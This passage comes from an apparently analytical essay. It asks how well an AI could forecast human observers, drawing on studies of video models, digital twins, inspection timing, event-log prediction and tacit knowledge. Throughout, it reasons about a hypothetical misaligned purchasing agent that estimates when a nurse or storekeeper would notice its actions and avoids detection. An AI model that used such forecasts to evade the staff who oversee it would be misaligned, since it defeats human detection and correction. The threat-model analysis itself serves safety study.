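Models were poor at this until recently. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models on 250 three-second videos of people doing things together. At least ten people had rated each video for qualities such as whether the people in it were communicating or acting jointly. The image and video models predicted ratings of physical features, such as the size of the scene, fairly well, but predicted the social ratings poorly. Language models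 did best on the social ratings, but only because people had written captions for the videos. Nearly all the models were image models, and none was a current chatbot that can watch video, so the study is better evidence of how computer vision developed than of what AI can do now.

Training has since closed part of this gap. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) collected 49,484 judgements about which of three videos was the odd one out, and used them to adjust fewer than 2 percent of a video model's parameters. Their best model then explained 81 percent of what any model could, given how much people disagreed with each other, which was about twice as much as before the adjustment. A few hundred students supplied all the judgements, so an AI developer could afford far more training of this kind.

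Newer models that take in sound and video directly can match people on some tasks. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed people and 26 models 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people chatting, and asked whether each pair had met before. Every pair was playing the same icebreaker game, so the topic didn't reveal the answer. With sound and picture, the best model was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the majority vote of about 30 people. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

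The model, however, recognised 92 percent of the strangers but only 42 percent of the pairs who knew each other, because it answered "strangers" most of the time. The majority vote correctly identified 75 percent of the strangers and 70 percent of the acquainted pairs. People were also more accurate with pictures than with sound alone, but the strongest models were not. These models seem to make little use of the visible behaviour that helps people.

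Predicting how particular viewers will react seems harder still. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of real participants and asked them to rate short videos as those people would. Even leading models showed only limited agreement with the participants. The models' ratings were too low on average. They were also too close to the middle of the scale, an example of under-dispersion, in which simulated people tend to differ from one another less than real people do.

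An AI purchasing agent that handles orders and invoices may never need to interpret facial expressions. The people observing it mostly see the effects of its actions, and judge them by how the work normally goes.

### Routines on paper and in practice

Organisations write down many of their routines, but these written procedures may not be enough to predict the routines themselves. In a 2003 article, the organisation researchers Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is people's general idea of it, for example that hiring means attracting, screening and choosing applicants. The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time. A written procedure may match neither. Feldman and Pentland argued that each performance can also change the general idea, so a routine can keep changing even when nobody decides to change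 it.

Suppose a hospital's manual requires the storekeeper to check every box before signing for a delivery. The storekeeper thinks expensive items need checking but bandages don't. On a busy Monday, the storekeeper signs for everything at the door and counts the expensive boxes after lunch. An AI that relied on the manual would wrongly expect someone to object to an unchecked box of bandages, and it wouldn't expect the count after lunch.

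Over time, people can come to accept things they would once have thought far from normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage, decided there was still a margin of safety, and went on flying. The damage recurred, and they gradually came to accept more of it. In January 1986 a joint failed after a launch in unusually cold weather, and all seven people on board the *Challenger* died.

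Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules, and each step looked reasonable to them given the one before. A model given only the original design would have predicted alarm at every eroded ring, but by 1985 the engineers expected to find damaged rings.

An AI with access to the engineers' documents could have learned what they had come to tolerate. The engineers recorded the damage and their reasons for accepting it, and Vaughan reconstructed the whole process from documents and interviews. But not everybody had grown used to the risk. Some people still recognized the danger, and the failure was in how their managers responded. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them.

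### Predicting the next step from records

Much office software keeps an event log, a list of what was done in each case and when. Researchers in predictive process monitoring use these logs to forecast what will happen next. The simplest method is to find all the past cases that began with the same steps and predict the step that most often came next. Suppose 100 past orders were approved, and 80 of them then went straight to delivery, 15 led to a query and 5 were cancelled. The method would predict delivery for the next approved order and be right about 80 percent of the time.

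Neural networks can also use timing and longer histories. In 2017, Niek Tax and colleagues used one that correctly predicted the next step in about 71 percent of cases in a software company's help-desk log, and about 76 percent in part of a Dutch bank's log of loan applications. Researchers have since tried larger models, including language models. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) compares a simple rule for picking the most likely next step with two kinds of neural network and a large language model.

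These accuracies are for single steps, and the chance of predicting every step correctly falls as the work gets longer. At 76 percent accuracy per step, a forecast of five independent steps would be entirely right only about a quarter of the time.

A rule can also score high yet completely fail to predict the events that matter for detection. In the example of the 100 orders, the rule that is right 80 percent of the time never predicts a query. A misaligned purchasing agent would mainly need to predict queries. From the log, it could estimate that about 15 percent of approved orders lead to a query, and perhaps that some kinds of order lead to more. But the log would not show that a storekeeper looked twice at a delivery and decided not to query it, because the software records only what people enter. A later section discusses how much working knowledge is never recorded.

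### Inspections people see coming

Some observation follows a routine that people have learned to predict without AI. Inspectors of American nursing homes usually arrive unannounced, but their visits tend to follow a predictable schedule. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and work harder as the next one approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern. The researchers estimate that making the timing unpredictable increases effort as much as inspecting 10 percent more often.

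Even very short notice of an inspection can change its results. In Las Vegas, a casino or hotel often contains several restaurants, and an inspector may visit more than one on the same trip. The first has no warning, but staff at the others can find out that the inspector is in the building. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used this to measure the effect of surprise. The same restaurant received 21 percent more penalty points, and 31 percent more citations for critical violations, when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later in a visit. Staff could evidently fix or hide, within a few hours, some of the problems that a surprise inspection would have found.

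Hospital staff seem to change their behaviour while inspectors are present, even without advance notice. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) studied nearly 2,000 unannounced visits by the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. Among Medicare patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 5.93 percent compared with 6.41 percent. The researchers could not tell what staff did differently. Because the visits were unannounced, the study provides evidence about how people respond to being watched, but not about how well they predict when they will be watched.

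Nursing-home managers had no special forecasting tools, so an AI with access to past inspection dates could presumably anticipate visits at least as well as they did. But the managers were predicting visits by officials, who come rarely and look for known problems. Of the five people in the hospital example, only the outside auditor works that way. The nurse opens the supply cupboard whenever a patient needs something, and past inspection dates don't help predict when that will be.

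## How well can AI predict one particular person?

To predict when the nurse will open the supply cupboard and whether anything in it will look wrong, an AI has to forecast one particular person. Researchers have mostly studied this with digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Twins do better than guessing, but mainly because language models can predict how people in general tend to answer. They are much worse at predicting how one person's answers will differ from another's.

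### Building and scoring a twin

Many researchers build their twins from a public dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The team asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and handling of money, which took each person almost two and a half hours. To make a person's twin, the researchers put most of that person's answers into the instructions for a language model. They held back the answers to some classic experiments on judgement and to 40 questions about buying products, then asked the twin those questions. A few weeks later they asked the people the same questions again, to measure how consistent each person's answers were.

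The usual score is:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. But poor guesses also score well, because few of them miss by the whole length of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, random guesses would score 0.67 on average, and a program with no information about the people would score 0.75 by always giving the middle answer.

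Researchers therefore also calculate, for each question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones across all the people. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and about 0 if they don't indicate who answers higher than whom. A program that predicts the same answer for everybody gets no credit on this measure.

### Funhouse mirrors

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from the same data on questions that were new to everybody. Its 19 studies compared 1,784 of the original participants with their twins on 164 outcomes, covering subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation.

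| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins kept almost nine-tenths of their advantage over random answers when the model was given no information about the person. Using the full set of answers did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount over using demographic facts alone. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

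Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only their demographics might both answer 3, so each is off by one point. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show which person feels less in control. An AI trying to predict which of its colleagues was most likely to notice something would need this kind of ranking, so the correlation is the more relevant figure.

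On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins also differed from one another less than the people did, which is the under-dispersion described earlier. Personal data changed the model's answers, but on average they stayed closer to the ones it gave without that data than to those of the people the twins represented.

Twins also tend to be too well informed and too rational. In Toubia and colleagues' study, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations. About 45 percent of people refused a risky vaccine in a hypothetical scenario, but only 4 percent of twins did. A twin of the hospital's accountant might therefore catch an arithmetic error that the real accountant would miss.

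Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation was 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down.

### Where the favourable figures come from

Toubia and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. Their twins were 71.7 percent accurate, while people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy, so the twins did about 88 percent as well as the people did.

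The two studies report similar accuracy but compare it with different things. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent on Toubia and colleagues' questions, which is 72 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest. The twins got only about 56 percent of the way from random guessing to that retest rate. Toubia and colleagues did not test a model that had only demographic facts or no personal data, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement over guessing came from knowing the individual.

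In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues made the idea of simulating real people widely known by building twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews conducted by an AI. The twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as well as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites figures from a later version of the study, in which twins built from interviews alone scored 83 percent and those with survey answers added scored 86 percent, compared with 74 percent for twins built from demographics alone. The twins did worse at predicting what people would do in economic games, at 66 percent.

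Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but they calculated it across the questions that one person answered. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, show how much the method of calculation matters. They tested several models as twins on Toubia and colleagues' data and got accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. Most correlations were below 0.30 when calculated across people, but they were medium to large when calculated across the questions that one person answered.

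A high correlation within one person is fairly easy to get. Almost everyone would worry more about missing cash than about a missing pen. A twin built only on that pattern could rank one person's worries roughly correctly, but it couldn't predict which colleague would complain about the pen.

### Who differs from the average

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, isolated the part of a twin's prediction that is about the individual. They used 12 experiments in which people had been randomly assigned to one of two conditions. From each person's answer they subtracted the average human answer in that condition, and from each twin's answer the average twin answer. They then correlated what was left:

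ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Here Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the condition. The median of ρ over the 12 experiments was 0.028. In one experiment, the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, but ρ was 0.003. The twins predicted fairly well how the wording would affect people on average, but gave almost no information about who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same wording.

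The team also asked whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. Under ideal conditions, twins can reduce the uncertainty (variance) of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ². To replace a tenth of the participants, ρ² must exceed 0.1, which requires a ρ above about 0.316. The highest ρ in the 12 experiments was 0.260.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the tasks had little to do with the information the twins had about people. Wang and colleagues therefore had six models predict how hostile Democrats and Republicans think the other party is, a more favourable test because a person's party obviously matters. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.222. The newer of two Qwen models did slightly worse than the older one.

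A model's average error can also hide which people it gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. With one way of asking the questions, GPT-4's scores for openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two smaller models that were given no posts had an average error of 0.47, slightly lower than GPT-4's.

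Across traits, the models mostly did better with people near the middle than with people at the extremes, and longer texts did not reliably help. All four models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Averages can still mislead, though, because any model that gives everyone a typical answer will look accurate on a group that is mostly typical.

### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

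People don't always give the same answer twice, and no forecaster can predict the part of their behaviour that varies by chance. Researchers often treat how closely people match their own earlier answers on a retest as the highest accuracy a digital twin could achieve. This is a useful benchmark, but a twin could in principle exceed it.

A forecaster can predict a person's reaction more accurately than the person's own reaction on another occasion would. Suppose a storekeeper questions a certain kind of odd delivery 80 percent of the time, at random. The storekeeper's reactions on two occasions will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because chance affects both. A forecaster who always predicts that the storekeeper will question the delivery will be right 80 percent of the time.

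The same reasoning applies to correlations. If people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of r, a perfect forecaster of their stable tendencies could reach a correlation of √r with either set of answers. Even if r were only 0.36, the forecaster could reach 0.6, about three times what Peng and colleagues' twins achieved. Human inconsistency is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that twins do badly.

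### Does chaos in the brain put people out of reach?

The chaos argument from AI Impacts, introduced earlier, sets a limit of a different kind. If an error in measuring the starting point has size δ₀ and doubles every T seconds, it reaches a size Δ, at which the forecast is useless, after:

t = T × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

The time over which a chaotic system can be forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so much better measurement extends a forecast only slightly. AI Impacts gathers evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. During an epileptic seizure, the uncertainty about the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At a doubling time of 0.4 seconds, measuring the brain a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about eight seconds. It is less clear whether ordinary brain activity is chaotic. Researchers disagree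 about whether scalp recordings show chaos or noise, though either would make exact forecasts difficult.

An AI trying to stay unnoticed needs only the probability that someone will notice, which may be predictable even if chaos makes that person's exact behavior unpredictable. Detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, but anyone with old records can estimate how often it rains in April. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts accept that the statistics of fairly simple chaotic systems are predictable even when single outcomes are not. They add that in more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

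Chaos would therefore protect human detection only if the nurse's chance of noticing something changed in ways that no outsider could follow. That chance does change, for instance after a run of night shifts or a quarrel with a colleague, but an AI could find out about many of these causes without knowing anything about the nurse's neurons.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument would also show that people can't make plans. It also points out that outside forces can make a chaotic system predictable. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but fast enough vibration will hold it upright. Rotas and alarms arguably make hospital staff more predictable in a similar way.

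Knowing the probability doesn't remove the risk. If a nurse has a 5 percent chance of noticing something on each shift, and the shifts are independent, the chance that the nurse notices it within 14 shifts is just over 50 percent. An AI could estimate the 5 percent perfectly and still not know on which shift the nurse would notice.

### What richer data would add

The main objection to all this evidence is that a survey is a poor substitute for working beside someone. An AI agent that had spent months reading a storekeeper's messages and handling their orders would have information that no questionnaire covers.

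Some studies with richer or more relevant data support this objection. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey that has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. Their best correlation across people was 0.590, roughly three times Peng and colleagues' average. Adding information kept improving accuracy, though by smaller and smaller amounts, and twins built from people's raw answers were more accurate than twins built from a written summary. The test questions came from the same survey as the data used to build the twins, so some probably covered subjects closely related to that data. This may explain much of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, since their questions came from new studies.

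Even a few relevant observations of a person can improve predictions about them. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting on a five-point scale. Models given a person's profile and seven of their ratings predicted the other three with 45 to 49 percent exact accuracy. Without the person's own ratings, no model did better than 39 percent. Including those ratings also made the predictions more varied.

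Accuracy also depends on how the AI uses the data. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built twins of 500 people from their past film ratings and had the twins rate 250 other films. The twins' ratings had a correlation of 0.349 with the people's real ratings. The researchers then used the twins' answers to work out how a rating of one film depends on ratings of the others, and applied that formula to each person's real ratings. This raised the correlation to 0.516, while adding the same real ratings to the twin's instructions raised it only to 0.406. The twins had captured how ratings of different films are related better than they had captured individual people. The scores of ordinary twins may therefore understate how much an AI could learn from the same data.

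Training a model directly on human behaviour has had mixed results. Centaur, published in 2025, is a language model trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the same model did without this training. Critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers pointed out that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than when built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur's underlying model was weaker. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that in follow-up work by the Centaur team, giving an ordinary chatbot a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

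Older studies did not use language models, but they had much longer records of what people did. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues analysed three months of phone records from about 50,000 people. They estimated that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's location, to the nearest phone mast, up to 93 percent of the time. Guessing the place where the person usually was at that hour was right about 70 percent of the time. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a statistical model using people's Facebook Likes judged their personalities more accurately than their friends did. With a few hundred Likes, it did about as well as a spouse.

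These results suggest that an AI with months of records could predict quite well where people will be and what they usually do, which would help it estimate whether they will encounter something. Their reactions to unusual events are harder to learn from records because there are few examples. Suppose the storekeeper has let 100 slightly odd deliveries pass without comment. The chance that the storekeeper will question the next one could still be as high as 3 percent, since someone with a 3 percent chance of questioning each delivery would let 100 in a row pass about one time in 20. If the next delivery is odd in a new way, the earlier 100 may be of little use in predicting the reaction.

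The twins in these studies also predicted answers and ratings, not what people would notice. The research on inattentional blindness showed that even direct tests of a person's abilities do little to predict whether that person will see something unexpected.

### The most observant person

Under-dispersion matters here because only one person has to notice. An AI that assumes its observers are more alike than they are will underestimate the most observant of them.

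Suppose twenty people on a ward each have a threshold for how odd something must be before they query it, and these thresholds follow a bell curve. The lowest threshold will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations below the average. Now suppose the AI simulates all twenty people and gets the average right, but its simulated people differ from one another only half as much as the real ones. It will put the lowest threshold at about 0.93 standard deviations below the average. About 17.5 percent of real people have thresholds below that point, so three or four of the twenty would query something that the AI expected nobody to query.

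The error is smaller if people differ only in how likely they are to notice something by chance, and the AI has the right average. If twenty people each independently have a 2 percent chance, at least one will notice about 33 percent of the time. If one person has a 40 percent chance and the other nineteen have none, the average is still 2 percent, and the chance of detection rises only to 40 percent. Underestimating how much people vary harms the AI's forecast most when the AI misses people who would reliably object.

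An AI could correct for this bias by assuming that people vary more than its simulations of them do. It would then expect someone on the ward to be unusually observant, but it couldn't identify that person from this correction alone.

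## What do observers know that was never written down?

One person on a ward may notice what nineteen others miss because that person knows something they don't. A storekeeper who has unpacked the same firm's boxes for ten years may sense that a delivery is wrong before opening it. Even if nobody has written such knowledge down, an AI trained on text may be able to predict when it will make somebody object. An AI can get some kinds of this knowledge quite easily, and it may not need to know what the storekeeper knows in order to predict what the storekeeper will do.

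### Knowing more than one can tell

The usual starting point is the work of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) points out that people who can ride a bicycle can't say how they keep their balance. His explanation is that people attend to one thing while relying on their awareness of many others. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on sensations in the arms, legs and inner ear. People can describe what they attend to, but they are often unsure of what they rely on, or don't know it at all. Turning their attention to one of these details doesn't help much, because the detail then loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

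In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) wrote about knowledge that people could easily put into words. He called it knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipping agent may know, for example, that a certain vessel is about to sail half empty. The agent could say so in one sentence, but the fact is worthless once the ship has left, and no central planner could collect all such facts in time to use them. Hayek concluded that practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else, because each person has information that the others lack. Sunstein's doubts about AI prediction, described earlier, start from this argument.

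In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical skill that people gain by working in one place. A harbour pilot takes over from an ocean captain near port because the pilot knows that harbour's currents and sandbars. Scott also argued that formal rules never cover everything a job requires. Taxi drivers in Paris, for example, could stop traffic just by obeying every rule of the road.

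In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with some effort but haven't, perhaps because it is a secret or because it never occurred to them to mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, which Collins illustrates with the rules of language, belongs to a society, and its members pick it up by living there.

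### Four reasons an AI might not know something

None of these classifications was designed for a machine that learns from records. For an AI, the most important distinction is why the knowledge is missing from its data, because the reason determines how the AI could acquire it.

| Why the AI lacks the knowledge | Example from the hospital | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can state it | The nurse senses that a patient is getting worse but can't say how | Records of what the nurse does next, or sensors that pick up the same signs |
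| Somebody could state it but never has | The storekeeper knows that one ward hoards gloves before holidays | A conversation with the storekeeper, or months of stock records |
| It is on record, but privately | The accountant complained about a supplier in an email | Access to the hospital's mail |
| It is too recent | A patient admitted last night needs a special dressing | Access to the ward's current records |

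An agent that works inside the hospital's systems may be able to look up the accountant's email and last night's admission, even though neither was in its training data. Private and recent facts help people detect an AI's actions mainly when the AI can't access those facts.

People can also learn to state what they once could not. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes a study of nurses who cared for newborn babies in intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When the researchers asked about particular cases one by one, the nurses described a range of signs. Some had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from a second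 hospital and led to a training programme, which spread widely. So the signs that these nurses once could not describe may well be in the training data of today's language models.

### Does unwritten knowledge detect trouble?

Gary Klein began studying fire commanders in the 1980s to find out how they make decisions in seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about one unusual and demanding incident. They identified 156 points in these accounts at which the commander could have done something else. Fewer than 12 percent showed any sign that the commander had compared two options. In over 80 percent, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. The interviewers looked for deliberate comparisons first and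 asked about other methods only when they found none, so they probably did not steer people towards saying they had relied on recognition.

Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells the study's most famous story. A crew was spraying water on flames in the living room of a house, but the fire did not react. The lieutenant noticed that the room had become much hotter and quieter, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. A minute after they gathered outside, the floor collapsed.

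The story shows that an expert can detect danger without being able to explain it, but it doesn't show how often such feelings are right. Commanders are better at remembering orders that saved a crew than orders that turned out to be unnecessary, and Klein and colleagues did not count false alarms.

Kahneman and Klein wrote their 2009 article to settle this question between them. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, cited a 1954 review of about 20 studies in which simple statistical rules beat clinicians' forecasts almost every time. The two nonetheless agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide.

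A ward nurse meets both conditions when judging patients, since patients get better or worse within days and the nurse usually finds out. But the nurse gets almost no such feedback about deliveries, so the evidence about nurses' intuition applies to a misaligned purchasing agent only if the agent's actions affect things nurses have learned to judge.

The evidence is strong for patients. In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four wards of one American hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, at the start of the shift and whenever it changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts. Reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 380 (77 percent) of the 492 possible deteriorations the nurses identified. The figure was 68 percent for nurses in their first year and 79 percent for the rest.

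Romero-Brufau and colleagues also compared the nurses' worry ratings with transfers to intensive care within the next 24 hours. A common measure of such forecasts is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scored higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nurses' worry ratings scored 0.92, better than most published scores based on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a worried nurse calls a doctor, which may itself lead to a transfer, and because the nurses could see the vital signs too. The researchers could not separate the nurses' intuition from deliberate reasoning.

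*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs that worry nurses, sorted into ten groups. Most are things like noisy breathing, clammy skin or restlessness, but one group is knowing that something is wrong without having a reason. That group came up in 11 of the 13 studies that explored how nurses recognise decline, but in none of the five that analysed nurses' emergency calls, perhaps because people who call for help feel they have to give a reason. An AI that learned only from records of such calls would get a misleading picture of what had alarmed the nurses.

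Simple observations that monitors don't record can also be better predictors than the numbers they do record. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 4,581 patients for whom staff had called an emergency team. A formula based on eight bedside observations, including cold skin, laboured breathing and a bluish colour, scored 0.790 at predicting death within 24 hours, compared with 0.704 for the standard vital-signs score. The researchers fitted the formula to the same patients they tested it on, at a single hospital, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

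### The photocopier that gave the wrong code

In offices, the best evidence comes from the anthropologist Julian Orr, who followed Xerox repair technicians in the 1980s. Xerox gave them thick manuals with step-by-step instructions for each error code. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand recounts one of the stories Orr recorded. Xerox had improved a circuit board so that it no longer burned out when a part called a dicorotron short-circuited. Instead, the copier shut down and displayed the code E053, whose instructions never mentioned dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours discovering that if they ran the machine to failure enough times, a second code occasionally appeared that led to the right part.

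The technicians passed on such discoveries by telling each other stories over meals. They also knew things about people, such as which customers had engineers who liked to fiddle with the settings. One technician began a visit by going through the wastepaper bin, because customers throw away bad copies. From these, the technician worked out that the customer had reported the wrong fault.

Orr observed and listened but did not measure how many faults the manuals would have missed, so the study has no success rates to compare with those for nurses. It does show how quickly written knowledge goes out of date, because the engineers who wrote the manual could not have described a fault that appeared only after the new board was introduced. Most of what the technicians knew was also easy to put into words. Xerox later built a database called Eureka, where technicians recorded tips for one another,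 and an AI agent with access to such a database would not need to hear the technicians talk.

### How much of it is missing from AI?

Language models have learned a great deal that nobody told them. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", though few could state the rule. Linguists have never completed a grammar of English, yet models write grammatically in English and dozens of other languages. Grammar was a leading example of collective tacit knowledge, which Collins had doubted machines could acquire without taking part in society as people do.

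Models could learn grammar because every sentence people write shows it in use. They can learn other unstated knowledge in the same way if its use leaves enough traces. A nurse's judgement of a patient's colour leaves few traces, perhaps only an extra check during the night. A cyclist's balance leaves none in text, though sensor recordings would show it.

Developers are also collecting knowledge on purpose. Companies that supply training data pay doctors, lawyers and engineers to write out how they would do realistic tasks and how to grade the results. This captures knowledge shared across a profession, but not what the storekeeper at one hospital knows. An agent could get that local knowledge by asking for it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that questioned simulated employees of simulated companies to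 reconstruct descriptions of databases. It recovered about 95 percent of what it was looking for, often without contacting the employee who had been the source. But the researchers had put the information into words before distributing it to the employees, so the result is weak evidence about knowledge that people struggle to express.

Sensors record some of what text leaves out, but only what their designers thought of measuring. Hospitals can now monitor a patient's vital signs continuously with wireless devices. Even so, *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that a checklist of nurses' worries could still help identify surgical patients who developed complications.

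Having access to records is also different from understanding them as an employee would. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that could search all the records of a generated, fictional company, including 2,500 sales deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. On 27 questions where the question itself or a document gave every rule needed for the answer, the four strongest models got between 22 and 25 right when they could run code. Eight additional questions depended on something that no question or document stated. In one, the sales system gave "timing" as the reason a customer had dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the customer had blamed an outage.

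Twelve agents tried each of these eight questions three times. The best, running on Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of its 24 attempts, while the agents running on four of the six models each got at most 6 right. The agents did best when somebody had stated the missing fact on a call. The two hardest questions required them to notice details such as which of several renewal offers was still valid on the day the customer signed. Only one of the 72 attempts at those two questions was correct. The four strongest agents searched less on these eight questions than on any others and never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible record.

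Gruenbaum and colleagues work for the company that makes the benchmark, tested agents on one generated company, and did not measure how well people would do. They describe the missing facts as the kind an employee learns in the first weeks. The weakest agent got nothing right, and the best agent's lead over it suggests that agents are quickly closing this gap in their knowledge.

Businesses have good reasons to give AI agents the knowledge their staff have. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) notes that general-purpose models lack an organisation's own knowledge by default, and that much of this knowledge is scattered across documents meant for people. It proposes a store shared by all of an organisation's agents. Such a store would make an honest purchasing agent better at its job, but a misaligned one would also learn more from it about what the staff regard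 as normal.

### Predicting an objection without knowing the reason

An AI trying to stay unnoticed needs to predict when the nurse will object, not to know what the nurse knows. It may be able to make that prediction without knowing why the nurse objects.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that nurses who are worried about a patient check on that patient more often and write more comments, which their colleagues rarely read. A hospital program called CONCERN can't detect that a patient looks pale, but it uses how often and when nurses assess the patient to estimate the risk that the patient will get worse in the next 24 hours, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

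Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested it over 60,893 hospital stays in 74 hospital units, giving its scores to a randomly chosen half of the units. In the units with the scores, 0.55 percent of patients died, compared with 0.95 percent in the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower in the units with the scores. The program had drawn useful information from the nurses' judgement without access to what they saw or felt.

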